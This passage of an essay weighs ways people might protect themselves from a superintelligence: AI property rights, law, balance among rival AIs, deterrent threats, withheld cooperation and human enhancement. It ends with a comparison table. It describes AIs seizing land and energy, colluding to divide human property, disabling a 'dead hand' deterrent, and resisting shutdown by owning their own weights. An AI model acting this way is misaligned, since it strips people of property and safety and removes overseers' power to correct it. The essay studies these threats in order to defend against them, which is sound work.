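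*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing it needs. People could hardly grant this and keep the power to correct a faulty AI, which Microsoft's draft code puts first. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that this conflict may not be real, because people can switch an AI off for a while without harming it permanently, though that would reassure only an AI that trusted them to switch it back on.

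### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks good laws matter more than giving machines the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he argues that if you had to retire to another country, you would care much more about low prices and safety from theft and violence than about how its people answered a survey of their values. He expects people to be like those retirees once machines are vastly more capable, with few skills to sell but able to live well on their property if the machines respect it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers.

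The machines would have a reason to obey the law because they would need it themselves. If they took people's property, each might fear that it would be next. Salib and Goldstein quote a similar case from Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they could not recover debts from anyone in prison. But the Inquisition continued despite the damage to trade.

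A stronger group can also keep legal protections for its own members and deny them to others. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. American settlers kept relying on property law among themselves while their government took Native land. Machines could treat Hanson's retirees the same way, because they could tell people from machines at least as easily as settlers could tell Native Americans from themselves.

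Authorities also have to catch those who break the law. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, defines a superintelligent economy as one in which some AI is far more capable than the institutions that have to check what it does and respond in time. An AI that could steal a company's assets in a minute and hide them in an hour would have little to fear from a court that took a year to reach a verdict.

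People might leave enforcement to other AIs. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI systems to write, interpret and enforce laws as well as use them. These systems could then change the rules that protected people's property, perhaps without breaking any law. Hanson's plan is most convincing while machines still depend on human courts and customers, and least convincing in the later period that he compares to retirement.

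### A balance among several AIs

*Against Coercion* argues that AI enforcers could stop a takeover because they would be as fast and clever as the AIs attempting it. This requires several AIs of similar strength. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that such a balance is possible because a small lead doesn't guarantee control. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, but could not dominate it. A large lead might be different, as it was when Europeans with guns met peoples without them.

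Wu expects people to be safer with several AIs than with one. Even if none cared about people, one might protect them because it thought a rival would gain more from their extinction. Suppose three AIs are equally strong and people's property is worth 90. If one AI tried to take all the property, the other two might each be willing to spend 10 to stop it from getting ahead.

They could also agree to take 30 each. None would then fall behind, and each would be better off than if it had protected people. Rivalry therefore protects people only while the AIs can't agree on how to divide the property or don't trust each other to keep the agreement. Being good at making agreements could help the AIs avoid a war, but it could also help them rob everyone else.

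Rivalry among powerful states can protect a weaker one or lead them to divide it. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory but remained independent, partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies. Poland's neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795, partly to keep any one of them from gaining too much.

Having many AIs does not guarantee a balance of power. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one system could act as a single decision-maker if they shared goals and coordinated well. Rivalry between AIs can also be deadly even if none of them wants people's property, as in Christiano's example of two AIs where neither can risk slowing its growth.

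### Threats and strikes

People might protect themselves by making an attack too destructive to be worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that each side is equally likely to win, and that would destroy 20% of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. Each side could expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would gain from agreeing to split the resources equally.

The same reasoning shows what a much weaker side could keep. If the AI wins with probability p and the war destroys a fraction D of everything, the AI can expect p(1 − D) from fighting. It would accept any deal that left it with more than this, so people could keep at most

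1 − p(1 − D).

With p at 99% and D at 20%, that is about 21%, even though people would almost certainly lose the war. If D falls to 1%, it is about 2%. So people's ability to destroy what the AI wants protects them more than their slim chance of winning.

Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system, which would automatically destroy resources useful to AI after a takeover. They take the name from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. Making the system automatic makes the threat more credible, because survivors might not want to ruin what was left of their world. But a false alarm could cause the disaster the system was meant to prevent, and a capable AI would try to disable the system before doing anything else. The threat also works only if people can convincingly promise not to carry it out when the AI behaves well.

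Withholding cooperation is less dangerous. People could refuse to work for the machines, supply their electricity or repair them. Thompson's sanctions and withheld output work this way, and so does the policy of repairing only helpful machines in Lo and Zhao's model. But the threat fails if enough people cooperate anyway. If the machines need only 1,000 technicians to keep their power stations running, they can offer those 1,000 a fortune, and a strike by the other eight billion people makes no difference.

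Both kinds of threat are strongest early, so people could use that period to demand inspections or limits on the machines' growth.

### Raising human abilities

People could also try to close the gap by becoming more capable. Yudkowsky, who supports a halt to advanced AI, has suggested using the time it would provide to make people more intelligent. Sutskever has reluctantly proposed that people become partly AI. If this worked, people could understand what the machines were doing, resist them and perhaps have more to trade.

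Biological methods of raising human intelligence are slow. Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that choosing embryos by their genes, with the technology of the time, would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better methods could add more, but a child conceived today would not reach adulthood until about 2045, while AI developers release new models several times a year.

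Connecting brains to computers might be faster, but the brain would limit the speed of the combined system. If a person still has to do 1% of the work at human speed, the system can be at most 100 times as fast as the person alone, however good the machine is. A machine working alone has no such limit, so a competitor would have a reason to leave people out. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain implants would be worth the medical risks for healthy people, who can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body.

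A computer simulation of a human brain could in principle run much faster than a brain. But if only a few people had fast simulations of themselves, they could become a stronger group, and everyone else would have to rely on their goodwill. Enhancement therefore needs enough time for most people to benefit, which probably means combining it with a ban or a long pause.

### Justice toward creatures who cannot resist

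Law, threats and trade all protect people less as people become weaker. David Hume thought justice had a similar limit. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". In his view, we would have to treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own only what we let them keep. Hume thought the rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who have to live together, and rules protecting these creatures would have no such use for the strong.

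Hume compared this to the way people treat animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to see that relationship in the same way, and to throw off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity". If he is right about justice, people could ask for kindness from a superintelligence they were unable to resist, but they could not demand rights.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum rejects the view that justice depends on being roughly equal in power or useful to others. She argues that people with severe disabilities, and animals, are owed the chance to live a flourishing life of their own kind. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work, so a society can't excuse itself from justice by adopting arrangements in which some people have nothing to contribute.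 On this view, a society whose economy was run by machines would still owe something to the people who could no longer contribute as a result.

Nussbaum and Buchanan explain better than Hume what the strong owe the weak, since a person who falls into a coma does not lose all claim to justice. But Hume's account better predicts what an indifferent group will do. Nussbaum's argument has more force with the people now deciding what to build, because they can still choose arrangements that don't leave others powerless.

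The table compares how the strategies would work against three of the ways a superintelligence, or AI more generally, could harm people.

| Strategy | Taking land and energy | Killing people to prevent a rival AI | Gradual loss of influence | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Prevents it | Prevents it | Helps, but weaker AI can still replace workers and officials | One capable group breaks the ban |
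| Property and contracts for AI | Helps while trade is worth more than seizure | Helps if AI no longer expects people to shut it down | Little help, since AI can buy land and influence legally | AI no longer needs people or their courts |
| Balance among AIs | Helps if rivals block each other | Helps a little, since one more rival matters less | Little help, and competition may speed it up | The AIs agree to divide what people own, or one gets far ahead |
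| Threat of destruction | Helps while people can destroy what AI wants | May backfire by giving AI a reason to strike first | No help, since there is no attack to answer | AI can disable the threat |
| Withheld cooperation | Helps while AI needs human work | Helps while AI needs human work | Helps if people act early and together | Machines can replace the strikers |
| Enhancement | Helps if people keep up | May backfire, since abler people could build a stronger rival | Helps those who get it | AI improves faster than people do |
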